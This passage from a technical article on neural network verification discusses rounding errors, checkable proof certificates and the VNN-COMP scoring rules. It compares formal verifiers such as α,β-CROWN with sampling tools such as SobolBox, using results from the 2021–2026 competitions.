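Whatever the deployed program does, the verifier has to round its own lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, which is called directed rounding. Few verifiers do this rigorously, according to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot. PyRAT does on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over rounding.

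Tsao and Talbot built a solver called JET that uses directed rounding on both kinds of processor. JET repeatedly splits the input box into smaller pieces. In each piece, it narrows the possible values of every unit, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the requirement that the output break the property. If no values remain, the piece contains no counterexample. JET also runs the network on the midpoint of each piece. If a piece reaches a width of 10⁻⁶ without an answer, JET sets it aside and can no longer return "holds".

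They compared JET with four verifiers on nine of the 100 SAT ReLU queries, with the verifiers' attacks switched off. α,β-CROWN returned "holds" for two queries that have counterexamples when run on CPUs, and for one when run on a GPU. PyRAT made the same mistake for two queries when run on a GPU. With directed rounding, PyRAT made no mistakes but settled only one query within five minutes.

Rounding is a plausible cause, because the counterexamples in this benchmark meet their conditions with no margin and a tiny error in a bound can exclude them. But Tsao and Talbot did not trace the individual mistakes. α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it ran attacks and a mixed-integer solver. A successful attack can therefore hide a weakness in the proof stage that matters on the queries where the attack fails.

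JET gave no wrong verdicts, but this is weak evidence that the program is sound. It found counterexamples to two queries and timed out on the other seven, so it never returned "holds". The argument for its soundness comes from its design, and the experiment mainly shows how much that design currently slows it down.

### Whether verifiers are any better than samplers

If a formal verifier can return "holds" on a network that has counterexamples, it may seem to offer nothing beyond a large random search. A user who relies on a wrong verdict is equally misled whether the cause was a bug or a missed sample. A wrong proof may even do more harm, because people are more likely to stop looking for counterexamples after a proof.

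If a search runs the deployed program, any counterexample it finds is a failure of that program, rounding included. A proof about exact real arithmetic can miss such a failure, which is a good reason to run attacks on a network even after a verifier has returned "holds".

But the two kinds of error have different causes. The auto_LiRPA library departed from the mathematics it was supposed to implement. Once the developers knew of a query that exposed the error, they could correct the faulty assumption for every later query with such a layer. The "or" bug was similar. In the search for the 206 hidden counterexamples, however, PGD may have worked exactly as designed, with no code to fix. A stronger attack might find those 206, but it could still miss counterexamples in the next network.

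This argument has limits. A defect that can be fixed in principle may go unnoticed for years, and nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors on SoundnessBench. The mismatch between real-number proofs and deployed programs is not an ordinary bug, and removing it would require a model of the hardware and software on which the network runs. A user needs a way to check a particular "holds" verdict without trusting the program that produced it.

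### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample certifies a "violated" verdict, but a "holds" verdict needs a longer certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that records every case split the verifier made. Each branch ends with a list of numbers that proves the branch contains no counterexample.

The network y = a − b from the previous section, with a = ReLU(x + 1), b = ReLU(x) and x between −2 and 1, has a very short certificate. The property is that y is at least −0.25, so a counterexample would have to satisfy a − b ≤ −0.25. The verifier splits on b:

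| Case | Conditions | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| b is off | −a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0, a − b ≤ −0.25 | 0 ≤ −0.25 |
| b is on | x + 1 − a ≤ 0, b − x ≤ 0, a − b ≤ −0.25 | 1 ≤ −0.25 |

Both summed inequalities are false, so neither case contains a counterexample. Here the conditions can be added as they are, but in general the certificate lists a multiplier for each one. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the conditions contradict one another. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker also has to confirm that the conditions follow from the network and the box, and that the cases cover every possibility.

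A certificate of this kind would expose both bugs described above. Wrong bounds for a pooling layer would not follow from the network's actual weights, and a proof that covered only the last wrong label would have no branch for the others. The checker would reject either proof even if no one knew a counterexample.

Rounding can spoil a certificate too, because rounded multipliers may not cancel exactly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic. Modern verifiers already compute linear bounds, so in principle they could export the multipliers behind those bounds. The solver could then use fast, inexact arithmetic, because an arithmetic error would produce a certificate that fails the check.

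The checker must still be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that this is much easier to ensure, because a checker is relatively simple, while a verifier is a large program optimised for speed and usually too complex to verify. Marabou can produce proofs, but its original checker is part of Marabou. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later checker that is certified, the first of its kind for neural networks.

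In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) go further towards independent checking. Their verifier combines Marabou with an existing solver for logical formulas and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that a separate checker can read. They report valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. In the rest, the user at least learns that the verdict lacks a valid proof.

Only a few verifiers produce proofs so far, and the proofs can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. Storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. A proof about the network in real arithmetic also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program.

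A sampler cannot produce a comparable certificate. Another program could confirm every input and output the sampler recorded, but the same record would also be correct for a network whose output spikes between the sampled points.

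## Sampling tools and formal verifiers in the same competition

VNN-COMP gives each entrant one overall score, whether the tool proves properties, searches for counterexamples or does both. Tools report "unsat" for both a proof and a confident guess, and the rules determine how much the difference affects their scores.

### Points, penalties and the burden of proof

The 2026 competition kept the previous year's scoring of 10 points for a correct verdict and −150 for a wrong one. For each benchmark, the organisers add up a tool's points and express the total as a percentage of the highest total any tool reached, so the best tool scores 100 whether the benchmark has 12 queries or 1,080. A tool with a negative total scores zero. The overall score is the sum of the benchmark scores.

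Benchmark scores cannot fall below zero, so further errors do not lower a tool's score on a benchmark where it has already lost all its points. If developers expect their tool to score zero on a benchmark, they also risk nothing by having it guess.

When tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" must supply a counterexample. This rule keeps an unsupported claim of violation from overturning a correct proof, but it also lets an unfounded "holds" stand until a counterexample is found. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both list requiring proofs for "unsat" ("holds") verdicts as a longer-term goal.

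### One point for an easy violation

According to Bak and colleagues, a counterexample in the 2021 competition earned 10 points if random tests and simple attacks had failed to find one for that query, but only 1 point if they had succeeded. A correct "holds" verdict earned 10 points, and a wrong verdict carried a 100-point penalty. The fastest tool on each query earned 2 extra points, and the second fastest earned 1.

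The 2021 results include a random sampler called randgen, which was not one of the twelve entrants and serves as a baseline:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Violations found by randgen | Violations found by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 28 | 47 |
| cifar2020 | 3,072 | 2 | about 42 |
| marabou-cifar10 | 3,072 | 1 | about 52 |

Random sampling found 60 per cent of the known violations in networks with five inputs but almost none in those with 3,072, as expected given that violating sets shrink as dimension increases. DNNF, the falsifier based on PGD, found 41 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations. It rewrites each query as a robustness problem so that it can use attacks designed for image classifiers.

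randgen proved nothing and scored 1.9 overall, compared with 779.7 for the winner. The low score reflects the discount as well as the weak search. At 1 point each, 28 violations are worth 28 points on a benchmark where a verifier could earn 1,390 points for proofs alone. At 10 points each, they would have been worth 280 of a possible 1,860, or a benchmark score of about 15.

The discount rewarded tools for results that simple testing could not produce. However, the score for a counterexample then depended on how thoroughly the organisers had searched for one themselves, since a longer random test would reduce some violations from 10 points to 1. The discount also left few points for a falsifier such as DNNF, because a simple attack also finds many of the violations that PGD finds.

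By 2025 the organisers had dropped the discount, so every valid counterexample earned 10 points. They had also raised the penalty to 150 points. In 2025 they removed the time bonus.

### A tolerance of one millionth

SobolBox entered under these rules in 2025 and took part in nine of the 16 regular benchmarks. It came last of seven tools, with a score of 593.3 against 1,566.9 for α,β-CROWN, even though only α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT received credit for more "holds" verdicts. The organisers credited SobolBox with 1,122 "holds" verdicts and 317 "violated" verdicts. It also received 55 penalties.

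The organisers then scored the competition a second time, also accepting counterexamples that missed breaking the property by no more than a millionth, and SobolBox's penalties rose from 55 to 437. The official ranking had allowed no tolerance when the organisers ran each counterexample to check it. But Kaulen and colleagues had found that rounding made some counterexamples give different outputs on different hardware, so an input could break the property on the machine that found it and narrowly satisfy it on the machine that checked it.

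A single benchmark accounts for the whole increase:

| Benchmark | "Holds" credited, exact test | Penalties, exact test | "Holds" credited, with tolerance | Penalties, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 795 | 21 | 413 | 403 |
| SAT ReLU | 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| ACAS Xu | 118 | 1 | 118 | 1 |
| Six others | 209 | 0 | 209 | 0 |

On safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark with 30 inputs, SobolBox received credit for 795 "holds" verdicts under the exact test, but 382 of these were marked wrong under the other scoring. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries in the benchmark, 433 as "holds" and 647 as "violated", and received full credit in both scorings. At most 433 of SobolBox's 795 verdicts can agree with α,β-CROWN's, so under the exact test both tools earned 10 points for opposite verdicts on at least 362 queries.

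SobolBox's "holds" stood without any evidence of its own because the burden of proof was on the counterexample, and one that narrowly missed was too weak to overturn it. The tolerance allowed other tools' counterexamples to count against SobolBox, but it didn't change what SobolBox had established about these networks.

The change lowered SobolBox's safeNLP total from 6,950 points to −54,170. Its overall score fell only from 593.3 to 529.0, because the benchmark score stopped at zero. SobolBox would have lost the same 64 points if its safeNLP total had been −10.

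The 33 penalties on SAT ReLU probably came instead from "violated" verdicts with a missing or invalid counterexample, which the organisers also count as errors. Half the queries in that benchmark have no counterexample, so a tool that printed "holds" after failed searches should have been right on some of them, but SobolBox received credit for none.

Formal verifiers were affected too. NNV, which has a mode based on conformal prediction for large networks, returned "holds" on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries and came first on that benchmark under the exact test. With the tolerance applied, 19 of those verdicts were wrong and NNV came last. The other 171 still counted as correct, although α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, had proved only 100 properties. NNV therefore earned at least 710 points for queries on which α,β-CROWN had found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Because benchmark scores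 are relative, NNV's total under the exact test also lowered α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 67.9.

The oddest result came from SoundnessBench. Every query in its 2025 version has a planted counterexample, so any "holds" verdict must be false, yet under the exact test NeuralSAT and CORA together received credit for 30 such verdicts. The organisers have since proposed using known answers as the ground truth when a benchmark supplies them.

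### Exact inputs in 2026

A tolerance can also make a true property look false. For example, a network that returns its input satisfies the property "output at most 1" on the input box from 0 to 1. But if the checker accepts inputs up to a millionth outside the box, then 1.000001 counts as a counterexample. One tool can then prove the property while another refutes it, and neither is wrong, because the proof covers the exact box and the counterexample lies just outside it.

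Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason the 2026 check allows no tolerance on the input. Two tools can still earn points for opposite verdicts on a borderline query, because a counterexample that needs the output tolerance of 0.0001 can't overturn another tool's "holds". The fixed software setup makes the outcome repeatable, but the reference run also rounds its numbers, so another correct implementation might give a different answer very close to the limit.

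The 2026 error counts need some care:

| Tool | Penalties in the regular track |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Most of the penalties at the top of the table are probably not for false proofs, so the table doesn't show that SobolBox is far more trustworthy than NeuralSAT. Agate had the bug that spoiled its counterexamples, and 661 of its penalties are on safeNLP, where 662 properties are violated. On the same benchmark, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties and credit for 573 counterexamples, a total of 659, which is close to the number of violated properties. It most likely found real violations but submitted inputs that failed the new check. If those 86 answers had earned nothing instead of losing 150 points each, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth, by about one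 point.

The competition deducts 150 points for an invalid counterexample to a property that really is violated, and the same for a false "holds" result. The first error wastes the user's time, while the second can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network.

### A sampler and a simple attack side by side

SobolBox finished 12th of 13 in 2026 with a score of 450.8, and SuperSimple finished ninth with 665.3. Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline, to measure how many queries simple methods can settle on modest hardware and to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. SuperSimple never splits a query, but with PGD and simple bounds it settled 149 of the 150 queries in MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers, while α,β-CROWN settled all 150.

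All of SuperSimple's "violated" verdicts come from PGD, so its results show what an ordinary gradient attack can find. Both tools have results on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | SobolBox | SuperSimple's PGD | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 42 | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 203 | 662 | 662 |
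| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 49 | 34 | 50 |
| Power grids (ml4acopf) | 22 to 402 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Distorted digits | 792, of which 8 vary | 8 | 8 | 8 |

On networks with few free inputs, SobolBox did as well as PGD or slightly better. On safeNLP, PGD found every known violation and SobolBox found fewer than a third. SobolBox also refines its samples with optimisers, but it has no access to the network's gradient.

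On SAT ReLU, SobolBox found 10 counterexamples in 2025 and 49 of 50 in 2026. The gain followed the addition of the separate mode for binary inputs, which rounds the Sobol points and so tests the corners of the box, where all the counterexamples lie. That mode never returns "holds", so SobolBox scored well there without making any unsound claims.

In 2026, SobolBox received credit for 204 "holds" verdicts, 203 of them on networks with at most five inputs. All 115 of its "holds" verdicts on ACAS Xu were correct, which we know because formal verifiers settled all 186 queries. Both its penalties came on the cGAN benchmark, where it found 10 of the 12 known violations and presumably returned "holds" on the other two.

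SobolBox returned no "holds" verdicts on safeNLP in 2026, so it could not repeat most of its earlier mistakes. The drop from 437 errors to 2 therefore doesn't show that the larger search made its "holds" verdicts reliable. SobolBox may have run out of time on safeNLP, where queries allow only 20 seconds. On ACAS Xu queries where the 2025 version took about 3 seconds to return "holds", the 2026 version took 65 to 69.

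### When an unproven "holds" pays

The threshold for a profitable guess, 15/16 or 93.75 per cent, is the point at which the average gain,

10q − 150(1 − q),

turns positive, where q is the probability that the guess is right. Under the 2021 penalty of 100, the threshold was 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

For a tool that guesses "holds" after every failed search, q depends on the quality of the search and on the queries themselves. Suppose a share b of the queries in a benchmark hold, and the search finds a share s of the violations. After a failed search, the property then holds with probability

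q = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s)).

In the 2025 safeNLP benchmark, 40 per cent of the properties hold, and SobolBox found 33 per cent of the violations. The formula gives q = 50 per cent, and about half of SobolBox's "holds" verdicts were in fact right. A failed search therefore raised the probability that a property holds only from 40 to 50 per cent. In LinearizeNN, 59 of the 60 properties hold, so guessing "holds" is right 98 per cent of the time without any search.

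Several benchmarks have no known violations. A program that printed "holds" for every query in the 2026 regular track, without running a network, would have scored 100 on each of four benchmarks (NN4Sys, VGGNet16, YOLO and the vision transformers), 73 on LinearizeNN and 4 on MetaRoom. It would have scored 0, the minimum, on every other benchmark. Its total of about 477 would have been higher than SobolBox's.

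A tool with a good attack could do far better. Suppose SuperSimple had skipped its bounds and printed "holds" whenever PGD failed:

| 2026 benchmark | Known violations | Found by PGD | Points as submitted | Points with "holds" after every failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 33 of 200 | 33 | 330 | 2,000 |
| safeNLP | 662 of 1,080 | 662 | 8,230 | 10,800 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 of 186 | 38 | 920 | 420 |
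| SoundnessBench | 45 of 60 | 0 | 110 | about −6,600, scored as 0 |

On CIFAR-100, the unsound version would have beaten every entrant, including α,β-CROWN with 1,600 points, and on safeNLP it would have tied for first. On ACAS Xu, where PGD missed nine violations, it would have done worse than the sound version. A tool could miss at most nine violations there and still gain from guessing, because each wrong guess cancels 15 right ones and only 139 of the properties hold.

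The penalty therefore discourages guessing after a weak search on a benchmark with many violations, but not after a strong attack or on a benchmark whose violations nobody can find. In the last two cases, readers can't tell from the results whether a tool guessed or had a proof.

Even a 99 per cent success rate is a weak reason to award points for guesses, because the rate depends heavily on how the queries were chosen. In TLL Verify Bench, each output limit and its direction are chosen at random, in a way that favours violated properties. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes pictures for which PGD found a counterexample, which shifts the mix towards properties that hold. An engineer verifying a new network can't assume either mix, so a tool's success rate in the competition is weak evidence that its next "holds" will be correct.

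The vision transformers also show how hard it can be to judge a formal verifier by its score. In 2026, ACT returned "holds" on all 200 of these queries and took first place on the benchmark. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark, proved 123. ACT's verdicts may all be correct, since no tool found a counterexample. But ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and Marabou's perfect result on the same transformer benchmark in 2023 turned out to be unsound. Without proofs that another program can check, ACT's 2,000 points don't establish that its verdicts are correct.

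### Checking BoxRL-NNV's verdicts

Das tested BoxRL-NNV, the predecessor of SobolBox, on the first network in each of the five ACAS Xu groups. Formal verifiers have since settled most of the same queries, so it is possible to check the 20 "holds" verdicts one property at a time:

| Property | "Holds" verdicts | Comparison with other tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | All correct; verifiers proved the property on all 45 networks in 2026 |
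| 2 | 3 | One correct, two wrong |
| 3 | 3 | All correct; Reluplex proved the property on these networks |
| 4 | 4 | All correct; Reluplex proved the property on these networks |
| 10 | 5 | No competition result, because the benchmark applies property 10 to a different network |

The correct verdict for property 2 is the one for the first network of the first group, where α,β-CROWN proved the property in about 2.5 seconds in 2026. FFN's counterexamples refuted the two wrong verdicts.

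Of the 15 verdicts with a known answer, 13 are therefore right. This success rate of 87 per cent, achieved with 100 sample points and a local optimiser, is below the 93.75 per cent at which guessing breaks even. Under the 2025 rules, these 15 verdicts would have earned 130 points and lost 300.

The tool's output also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. BoxRL-NNV returned "holds" for property 2 on three networks, after 0.95, 0.75 and 0.73 seconds, but only the first verdict is correct. SobolBox, which runs a much larger search, gave no verdict in 2026 on the query that BoxRL-NNV had answered correctly.

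### Four results instead of one score

A single score combines results that users may value very differently. An engineer looking for faults before a test flight needs counterexamples and may not care whether the tool can prove anything, while one preparing a safety case needs proofs, and one false "holds" may outweigh a thousand correct ones. A fair comparison of samplers and verifiers should therefore report violations found, properties proved, wrong verdicts and time separately, and should not count an unproven "holds" as a proof.

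For five of the 2026 entrants, the figures look like this:

| Tool | Violations found | "Holds" from a proof method | "Holds" from samples | Penalties | Time on the first ACAS Xu query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 s |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 s |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 s |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 0 | 14 | not settled |
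| SobolBox | 355 | 0 | 204 | 2 | 69.1 s |

(Vibecheck, the runner-up, is a formal verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.)

Speed is a common reason to prefer sampling, and it can be a good one when the goal is to find counterexamples. On several violated ACAS Xu queries, SobolBox needed less than half a second, about as long as α,β-CROWN. The advantage disappears for properties that hold. On the first ACAS Xu query, SobolBox spent over a minute on a search that could not prove the property, while three verifiers proved it in less than four seconds. The three verifiers used a GPU and SobolBox used a 64-core processor, but the organisers chose machines of equal cost.

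The totals also depend on how many queries each tool attempted. SobolBox has results on 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks and SuperSimple on 17, so the totals partly measure how many kinds of network each tool supports. The table of the seven benchmarks they share is a better guide to how well the two tools search.

Penalties should be further split into false "holds" verdicts and invalid counterexamples, because a user would want to know which kind of error a tool made. SuperSimple's 14 penalties all come from SAT ReLU, where the counterexamples have no margin. The penalties could be for invalid counterexamples or for false proofs caused by rounding, which Tsao and Talbot suspected when α,β-CROWN made errors on the same benchmark.

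The 2021 distinction between easy and hard violations would also be useful again, with easy violations counted separately instead of earning fewer points. On safeNLP in 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PGD each found 662 violations. The verifiers added proofs that the other 418 properties hold.
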